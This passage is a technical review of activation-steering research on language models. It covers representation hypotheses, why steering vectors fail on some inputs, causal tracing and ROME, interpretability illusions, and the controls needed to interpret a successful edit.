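Steering with one fixed vector makes most sense if the linear representation hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the space of hidden states, and moving a state along that direction changes the concept in the output. In a stronger form of the hypothesis, concepts that can vary independently, such as a text's language and its sentiment, also have orthogonal directions under a suitable inner product. Adding a concept's direction would then change that concept on every input without changing the others.

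Tan and colleagues point out that any continuous function looks linear over a small enough region. Successful steering on inputs like those a vector came from is therefore evidence only of local linearity, while the hypothesis requires the same direction to work everywhere. In their tests, vectors carried over reasonably well to prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Across the sets, steerability in the original and changed settings had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Transfer tended to be worse when the new prompt changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, but this relationship was weak.

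### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea that concepts are directions but drops the requirement that independent concepts be orthogonal. When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, as in superposition, some of their directions must overlap at least slightly.

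Take one input with state $r$, and let $r_c$ be the state that goes with a fluent answer expressing concept $c$. The difference between them is a sum of contributions from many concepts:

$$v_d=r_c-r=\sum_i \alpha_i\,a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its contribution. The line along $v_d$ is the **axis** of the cylinder. It is the ideal route for this input, because it leads to an answer that is fluent and has the concept.

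Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The contributions sum to a vector on the axis, so their perpendicular parts cancel. Gao and colleagues summarise the perpendicular parts in a **normal plane**, which contains the perpendicular part of the target concept and the main direction among the perpendicular parts of all the others.

A real steering vector comes from many examples, so it rarely points exactly along the axis of a new input. It splits into

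$$v=v_{\text{axis}}+v_{\text{plane}}+\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a remainder with little effect. The direction of $v_{\text{plane}}$ within the plane is called its phase. If the target concept contributes more to $v_{\text{plane}}$ than all other concepts together, the phase lies in a **sensitive sector** and the concept appears early. At other phases, the competing concepts delay or suppress it. Since each input has its own axis, plane and sectors, one vector can help on one input and fail on the next, even at the same angle to both axes.

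Gao and colleagues prove that knowing $v_d$ is enough to compute how far $v$ departs from the axis, which indicates how strong the effect in the plane will be. They also prove that $v_d$ and $v$ don't determine the sensitive sector, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same $v_d$. Suppose three concepts in two dimensions have the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. A difference of $(0.6,0.8)$ could be one unit of the third concept, or 0.6 units of the first plus 0.8 of the second.

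The negative result rules out predicting the sector from those two vectors alone. Other measurements of the model might still reveal it, so the result does not show that steering is unpredictable.

### Tests on 100 concepts

To look for the structure directly, Gao and colleagues optimised steering vectors for single inputs, with lengths from 0.1 to 2 times that of $v_d$. They took the main direction among these vectors as the cylinder's axis and the next two as its plane, then measured how well the model predicted a target sentence at many points in the cylinder. In the original Gemma 2B, the three directions held 95 per cent of the variance. Every optimisation began from a multiple of the same $v_d$, so one direction was bound to dominate, which makes that figure weaker evidence for the structure.

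The average loss varied by 6.05 along the optimised axis and by 0.51 between phases. For cylinders with randomly chosen axes and planes, it varied by 1.59 and 0.07. The phase therefore affects the loss more than it would in a random cylinder, but on average much less than the position along the axis does.

The main tests used 100 AxBench concepts on Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat, and Gao and colleagues later repeated them on Qwen2.5 14B. A judge model labelled each answer as normal, related to the concept, or corrupted.

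In one test, shrinking the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each input's axis meant that both the concept and corrupted text appeared only at higher strengths. This agrees with the hypothesis, but shrinking that part also shortens the whole vector. If a vector is at 60 degrees to the axis, removing the perpendicular part halves its length. Under almost any explanation, a shorter vector would need a higher strength to produce either effect.

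In another test they compared pairs of inputs for the same concept. If $v_d$ determined the sector, inputs with similar difference vectors should need similar strengths before the concept appears. The correlation was −0.034, and 0.019 in one layer of the Qwen model, and neither was significant. The hypothesis predicts this lack of correlation, but noise in measuring the strength at which a concept first appears could also explain it.

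### How much strength each position tolerates

Before these tests, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest strength at which most cases began to produce corrupted text. They did this for four choices of positions, using unnormalised differences of means.

| Edited positions | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt and generated tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
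| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |

A single token tolerated about 17 to 27 times the strength that the full sequence did. This fits the earlier result that editing fewer tokens takes more strength for the same effect on attention. But the number of edited tokens can't be the whole reason, because editing every generated token was no worse than editing one. Most of the damage seems to come from editing the whole prompt, perhaps because later tokens can then no longer recover the question from it.

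The answers were at most 32 tokens long, so any collapse after that point would have gone undetected, and the tolerance for edits to generated tokens may be much lower in a long answer. The table also lists the highest strength before the text becomes corrupted, not the strength at which steering works best.

### Simpler explanations

Some of the variation may have a more ordinary cause than sectors, such as a poorly estimated vector. Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while those computed from different samples of 200 to 500 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Their main experiments used 250 examples, and a third of inputs still moved the wrong way, so sampling noise can't be the main cause there. It does matter with small sets, and Bas and Novak found that a vector for a vegan persona could be used at higher strengths when it came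 from more examples.

A steering vector can be estimated precisely and still represent the wrong thing. Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors from all seven types performed about equally well and worked on the same datasets.

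The geometry of the training examples did predict success. Steering worked better when the differences between individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when positive and negative states formed separate clusters along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues measured this separation as the distance between the two means relative to the spread around them. Suppose half the pairs differ by $(4,1)$ and the other half by $(-2,1)$. The mean difference is $(1,1)$, which has a cosine of 0.86 with the first difference and −0.32 with the second. Steering along the mean could well move inputs of the second sort the wrong way, even without sectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same data, concludes that one fixed vector is too simple to match how the model represents many behaviours.

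Bas and Novak found no such relationship. Across their 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with the trait score. The two results may not conflict, because Bas and Novak don't describe dividing the separation by the spread, so two widely spread groups of examples could overlap and still count as well separated.

Steering can fail at a layer even when target answers are linearly separable from others there. Billa trained a linear classifier that distinguished them with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect. Across 24 pairs of answer classes, the logit-lens score predicted the steering effect much better than classifier accuracy did, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Those tests covered only single-token answers.

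The remaining candidate is a **prompt that already favours or resists the behaviour**. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering and context each add to the log-odds of a behaviour. With $N$ examples of the behaviour in the prompt,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+a\,\alpha+\gamma N^{\kappa}$$

where $b$ is the model's initial leaning, $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. An edit that adds 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but it raises 0.01 only to 0.07 and 0.95 only to 0.99. The same push can therefore flip the answer to one prompt and leave two others as they were. On Llama 3.1 8B, with personas such as narcissism and up to 128 examples in the prompt, the formula's predictions for held-out strengths had a correlation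 of 0.98 with the measured probabilities.

This explains many edits that appear to do nothing, but not those that push the wrong way. With two possible answers, the log-odds are the logit difference that Tan and colleagues measured. If steering added the same constant to that difference on every input, every input would have the same slope, but in their data the slopes vary widely and differ in sign. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over many prompts, where such differences disappear.

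Researchers can also be too quick to attribute an edit's small effect to the starting probability. Billa's vector for gender raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012, which Billa attributes to a starting value of about 0.4. But a shift of 2 in the log-odds would have raised 0.4 to 0.83, so a much larger increase was possible from that starting value.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

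The explanations based on estimation and format are the easiest to test. An experimenter could build two vectors from separate halves of a large set of examples and apply both to the same questions, with the answer letters in both orders. The failures come from estimation if different questions fail with each vector, and from format if swapping the letters reverses the effect. To test the starting probability, the experimenter would compare only questions with the same unsteered logit difference and measure how much of the variation in the visible answers remains.

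To test whether the geometry of the examples explains the failures, the experimenter would record each test input's own difference vector and check whether the edit fails where that vector points away from the steering vector. If this accounts for most of the failures, few remain that sectors could explain.

Sectors themselves need a test that keeps the length of the edit and its angle $\theta$ to the axis constant. With $\hat a$ as the axis and $e_1$ and $e_2$ as perpendicular directions in the plane, all of length 1, the edit would be

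$$v(\varphi)=\lVert v\rVert\big(\cos\theta\,\hat a+\sin\theta\,(\cos\varphi\,e_1+\sin\varphi\,e_2)\big)$$

and only the phase $\varphi$ would change. If length and alignment are all that matter, every phase should work equally well. If there are sectors, some phases should succeed and others fail, in the same places when the experimenter samples new answers. Gao and colleagues scanned phases in a similar way, but they scored a target sentence that they had already used to find the plane. A stricter version would score freely generated answers and include planes chosen at random.

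Fan and colleagues found some evidence that failures can be predicted. They ran the first few tokens of a steered answer through the model again without the edit, compared the hidden states from the two runs, and trained a classifier to predict the outcome of the full answer. On concepts absent from its training data, the classifier reached an F1 score of about 0.7, averaged over the three outcomes, where 1 is perfect. This doesn't contradict the negative theorem, because the classifier uses states that the edit has already changed. Some of its success may also come from easy cases, such as very strong edits that almost always ruin the text. Testing it on a single concept at a single strength would show whether those early states can be used to predict which inputs will fail.

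## What a successful edit shows about the model

Suppose that adding a vector makes a model answer in Spanish. This shows only that the vector can cause Spanish answers. We would need other evidence to conclude that the model uses this direction whenever it writes Spanish, or that it stores the choice of language in the edited layer.

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour. It is necessary if removing it stops the behaviour on inputs that would otherwise produce it. Steering by addition tests sufficiency, and a direction can pass this test even if the activation along it never varies in unedited runs. Necessity is stronger evidence that the model uses the direction, but it doesn't show that the information is stored at the edited place, because the information may only pass through there.

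Researchers sometimes use steering to test whether a model uses the information that a probe can read from its activations. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) trained probes on video models to read whether a ball was rolling left or right. It then regenerated videos in which the ball had rolled left, with the same random seed but with the "right" direction added to the activations, and this often reversed the motion. This is better evidence of use than the probe alone, since a model can contain readable information that has no influence on its output, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out. But the ball would also change direction if the edit worked by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

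### Causal tracing

Causal tracing looks for the hidden states that carry a fact during ordinary computation. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the program records every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model usually loses the answer.
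3. In the restoration run, the program uses the corrupted input again but puts back the clean state at one token and one layer. Everything after that point runs without further edits.

The indirect effect of the state is the amount of probability that it recovers:

$$\mathrm{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

If the probability of "Seattle" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 after restoration, the indirect effect is 0.30, out of a total drop of 0.85. Repeating the restoration run for every token and layer shows where restoration helps.

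Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2-XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoration also worked at the last prompt token in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

Restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues restored that token's state but held its feed-forward blocks at their corrupted values, restoration in the lowest layers stopped working, so its effect had depended on the feed-forward blocks above. They proposed that these middle-layer blocks recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the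 prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in four models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right.

Meng and colleagues developed ROME to test the storage claim. ROME writes a new fact into the weights of one feed-forward block, and its success in the middle layers seemed to confirm that the model stores facts there.

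### Where edits work best

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. If tracing finds the right place to edit, a fact should be easier to change at a layer where restoration had a large effect. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

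$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

The score's correlation with the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to recover the right answer from a noisy subject,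 which is the task most like tracing itself.

Hase and colleagues explain that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. The places where tracing shows information about a fact travelling need not be the places where an editing experiment shows that the answer can be changed. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME also works better than at other tokens.

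*Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) argues that a successful edit is necessary but not sufficient for a claim about where a model encodes something, because edits elsewhere might work equally well. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found such a case by repeating Inference-Time Intervention, which steers Alpaca towards truthful answers through selected attention heads. With ordinary difference-of-means vectors, the 16 heads chosen by probes did much better than random sets of 16, which looked like strong evidence that those heads encode truthfulness.

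Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set. The chosen heads now did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but so did many of the random ones. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five matched full fine-tuning on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The probes may have found the heads where a difference of means gives a usable vector, which need not be the heads where the model represents truth. The single-head result is a little weaker than it appears because the strength of the trained edit depended on the outputs of every head in that layer, so the edit could still draw on information from the others even though it wrote through only one.

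Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, compared three ways to identify the layers responsible for a failure. They corrupted the input text with typos, scanning errors and similar noise, then tested which layers' states changed most, at which layers restoring the clean state recovered the answer, and at which layers a small trained adapter could repair the damage. In the two models where restoration was reliable enough to interpret, the layers that changed most tended to be the ones where restoring the clean state helped least, with correlations of −0.72 to −0.88. Restoration worked best in the early layers.

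Adapters did best in the deepest layers, though they hardly helped even there. The best one gained 1.1 percentage points on arithmetic in Llama 3 8B, while one at layers 5 to 9 lost 6.4. Labiosa and colleagues explain that restoration inserts exactly the right state for one input, whereas an adapter applies a learned correction to every input, including clean ones, and an early correction disturbs every later layer. These results concern corrupted text and trained adapters, so they don't show which layer is best for a steering vector. The correlations also rest on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers.

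### Edits that open an unused path

A tiny network shows how an edit can change the output in the expected way without touching the information that the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x)$, and outputs

$$y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x$$

The number reaches the output through $h_3$. The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero.

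Subspace patching copies one direction of a hidden state from a run on input $A$ into a run on input $B$. With $\hat v$ as the direction, scaled to length 1,

$$h_B\leftarrow h_B+\big(\hat v^{\top}h_A-\hat v^{\top}h_B\big)\hat v$$

Suppose $B$ is 1 and $A$ is 5.

| Direction copied | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
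| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Copying the mixed direction looks as successful as copying $h_3$. The copied difference between the inputs comes from $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, but the patch turns that difference into a value of $h_2$ that never occurs naturally. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

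The experiment used GPT-2 Small and a set of unfinished sentences. In one example, Mary and John go shopping, John hands some milk to someone, and the model has to name that person. The researchers trained one direction in the feed-forward block of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer, each to make the model prefer "John" to the correct "Mary". The table gives the average reduction in the gap between the two names' logits. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

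| What the program copies | Feed-forward block (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The entire state | −8 | 123.6 |

In the feed-forward block, the disconnected part is what the output matrix maps to zero, which is at least three-quarters of the dimensions because the matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768. This part can't affect the output by itself, yet removing it from the patch took away most of the effect. Copying the whole state did nothing useful. In the residual stream, the disconnected part is what three attention heads that matter for this task can't read. There, the original patch, the patch without the disconnected part, and the copy of the whole state all worked.

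Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it. Steering usually edits the stream, so it should be less prone to the illusion too. But adding a vector is a weaker test than patching, because it can change the output even when activations along the vector's direction are the same for every input. In the toy network, adding 2 to $h_2$ also turns an output of 1 into 5.

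The illusion may explain part of what Hase and colleagues found. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit often has nearly the same effect as an edit along one direction, and that this effect vanishes when the direction's disconnected part is removed. ROME could therefore work in a layer that doesn't store the fact, by opening a path the model doesn't normally use.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for the illusion also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, even the $h_3$ direction has a disconnected part:

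$$(0,0,1)=(0,-0.4,0.8)+(0,0.4,0.2)$$

The first vector on the right has no effect on the output because $2\times(-0.4)+0.8=0$. Patching with only the second vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so $h_3$ would count as an illusion too. In their view, real states usually vary partly in directions that don't affect later computation, and this is simply how networks represent things.

However, their calculation doesn't normalise the shortened vector. Scaled to length 1, that vector gives the full output of 5. The mixed direction then also passes the test, because the network's single output number depends on only one direction and both candidates reduce to it. The toy example therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the example's distinction between real and illusory directions artificial, since rotating the hidden values can swap their roles.

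In GPT-2, the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They note that the logit gap can halve without changing the answer, for example when the answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so a component that closes half the gap matters. Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment that trained each direction on a single pair of facts, because such a direction may only encode "return this answer".

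Both groups found a residual-stream direction that changes the answer in at least 70 per cent of cases. They disagree mainly about what to call the feed-forward result. Editing along the feed-forward direction had an effect that copying the feed-forward block's whole natural state did not have, so the edit's success is poor evidence that the block normally carries the information.

### Comparing an edit with the model's own states

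In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested more directly whether a model uses an edited value. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and, after each one, write down the current state, which included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's hidden representation of that bit and left the written text alone. If the model computes from the edited value, it should apply the next move to the new state.

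The edit worked in 80 per cent of cases under one set of rules and 91 per cent under another, while edits in random subspaces of the same dimension worked in about 2 per cent. When Shih and colleagues kept the edit but changed the next move, the result changed to match, which could not happen if the edit merely favoured one answer.

They then examined function vectors, which are sums of attention-head outputs that transfer a task. They gave the model a prompt whose worked examples had shuffled answers and tested whether the vector could restore the task. The effective vector for English-to-Spanish translation in Llama was 26 times as long as the typical difference between the states for correct and shuffled prompts. The one for changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen was 77 times as long. These vectors achieved 82 and 54 per cent of a reference effect, respectively, while vectors of natural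 size had very little effect.

Inserting the correct prompt's state at the edited layer also failed. It produced less than 2 per cent of the gain from inserting the correct states at that layer and all later ones. The steering vector therefore doesn't work by recreating the state that the model would normally have at that layer. Later layers may still turn the steered state into one the model would normally have, and the one-layer transplant may fail only because the last token keeps attending to the shuffled examples. Shih and colleagues chose two settings where steering was strong, so the results don't show how common such oversized edits are.

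### Locating attention heads for long answers

Tracing a fact needs only the probability of one word. Writing in verse has no such word, so Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, score whole answers. They ask a model the same question with an instruction to use verse and with an instruction to use prose, and keep both answers. They then run the prose prompt, replace the output of one attention head $z$ with its output from the verse prompt, and compute

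$$\log P(\text{verse answer}\mid z\leftarrow z_{\text{verse}})-\log P(\text{prose answer}\mid z\leftarrow z_{\text{verse}})$$

The method steers the heads with the highest scores. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested it on verse, refusal and sycophancy in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, and averaged success over many steering strengths and numbers of heads. An answer counted as a success only if it fully expressed the concept and was fluent and relevant.

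| How they chose the heads | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Replacing each head's output | 40 |
| A faster gradient approximation | 40 |
| Probe accuracy | 34 |
| At random | 27 |
| Setting each head's output to zero | 26 |

Setting a head to zero shows whether the model depends on it to distinguish the two answers. Steering the heads identified this way worked no better than steering random ones, so a head can be necessary without being a good place to steer.

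Location mattered most for simple vectors. With a difference of means, at least one causal method beat the probe or random baseline in 94 per cent of comparisons. With trained ReFT edits, that fell to 44 per cent, which is consistent with Wang and Veitch's finding that optimisation can make steering work at almost any head. On some models and tasks, steering all heads at once gave equally good control. Knowing where to steer therefore helps keep an edit small, but isn't always required for good control.

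### Controls

Each control below rules out a different mistaken reading of a successful edit.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random directions of equal norm | Any disturbance of that size would have the same effect |
| Unrelated questions | The edit shifts answers in general |
| Several strengths | The result depends on one setting or an unnaturally large edit |
| Removal as well as addition | The direction can cause the behaviour but normally plays no part in it |
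| Held-out prompts | The edit fits only the examples used to make or tune it |
| Equally well-trained edits at other places | The chosen place is nothing special |

Vectors for other tasks are a stricter control than random vectors, which are easy to outperform. In experiments by Shih and colleagues, Llama responded selectively to its own task vector, but Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same size.

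In Hahami and colleagues' introspection tests, unrelated questions revealed the general shift towards "yes". Tests should also cover behaviours closely related to the target. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that flattering agreement and agreement with facts are linearly separable in the hidden states, yet a steering direction made from both did not seem to affect one more than the other. A test with only flattering prompts would not have shown this. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measures such effects by steering one behaviour and scoring another, without assuming that cosine similarity predicts them.

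Which heads steer a model better can depend on the strength of the edit. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered 10 per cent of Qwen's heads towards verse at strength 5, the causally chosen heads succeeded 70 per cent of the time and random heads 12 per cent. At strength 10, the causally chosen heads succeeded 34 per cent of the time and random heads 82 per cent. Tests should therefore cover a range of strengths, including an edit as large as the natural difference between states, since a much larger one may work by pushing the model into states it does not normally enter.

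Removing a direction can give a false negative, because self-repair may keep a behaviour going even if the model normally uses that direction to produce it. If removal does stop the behaviour, the experimenter still has to check that other abilities remain, because general damage would stop it too.

Held-out prompts should come from a different source than the examples used to build the vector, and the experimenter should fix the layer and strength before using them, as in *How Far Can You Steer?*. Success rates can be much lower on such prompts. Steering Qwen against sycophancy succeeded every time at many settings on the prompts used to build the vectors, but the best settings for the three models succeeded only 10 to 30 per cent of the time on a separate set of sycophancy questions.
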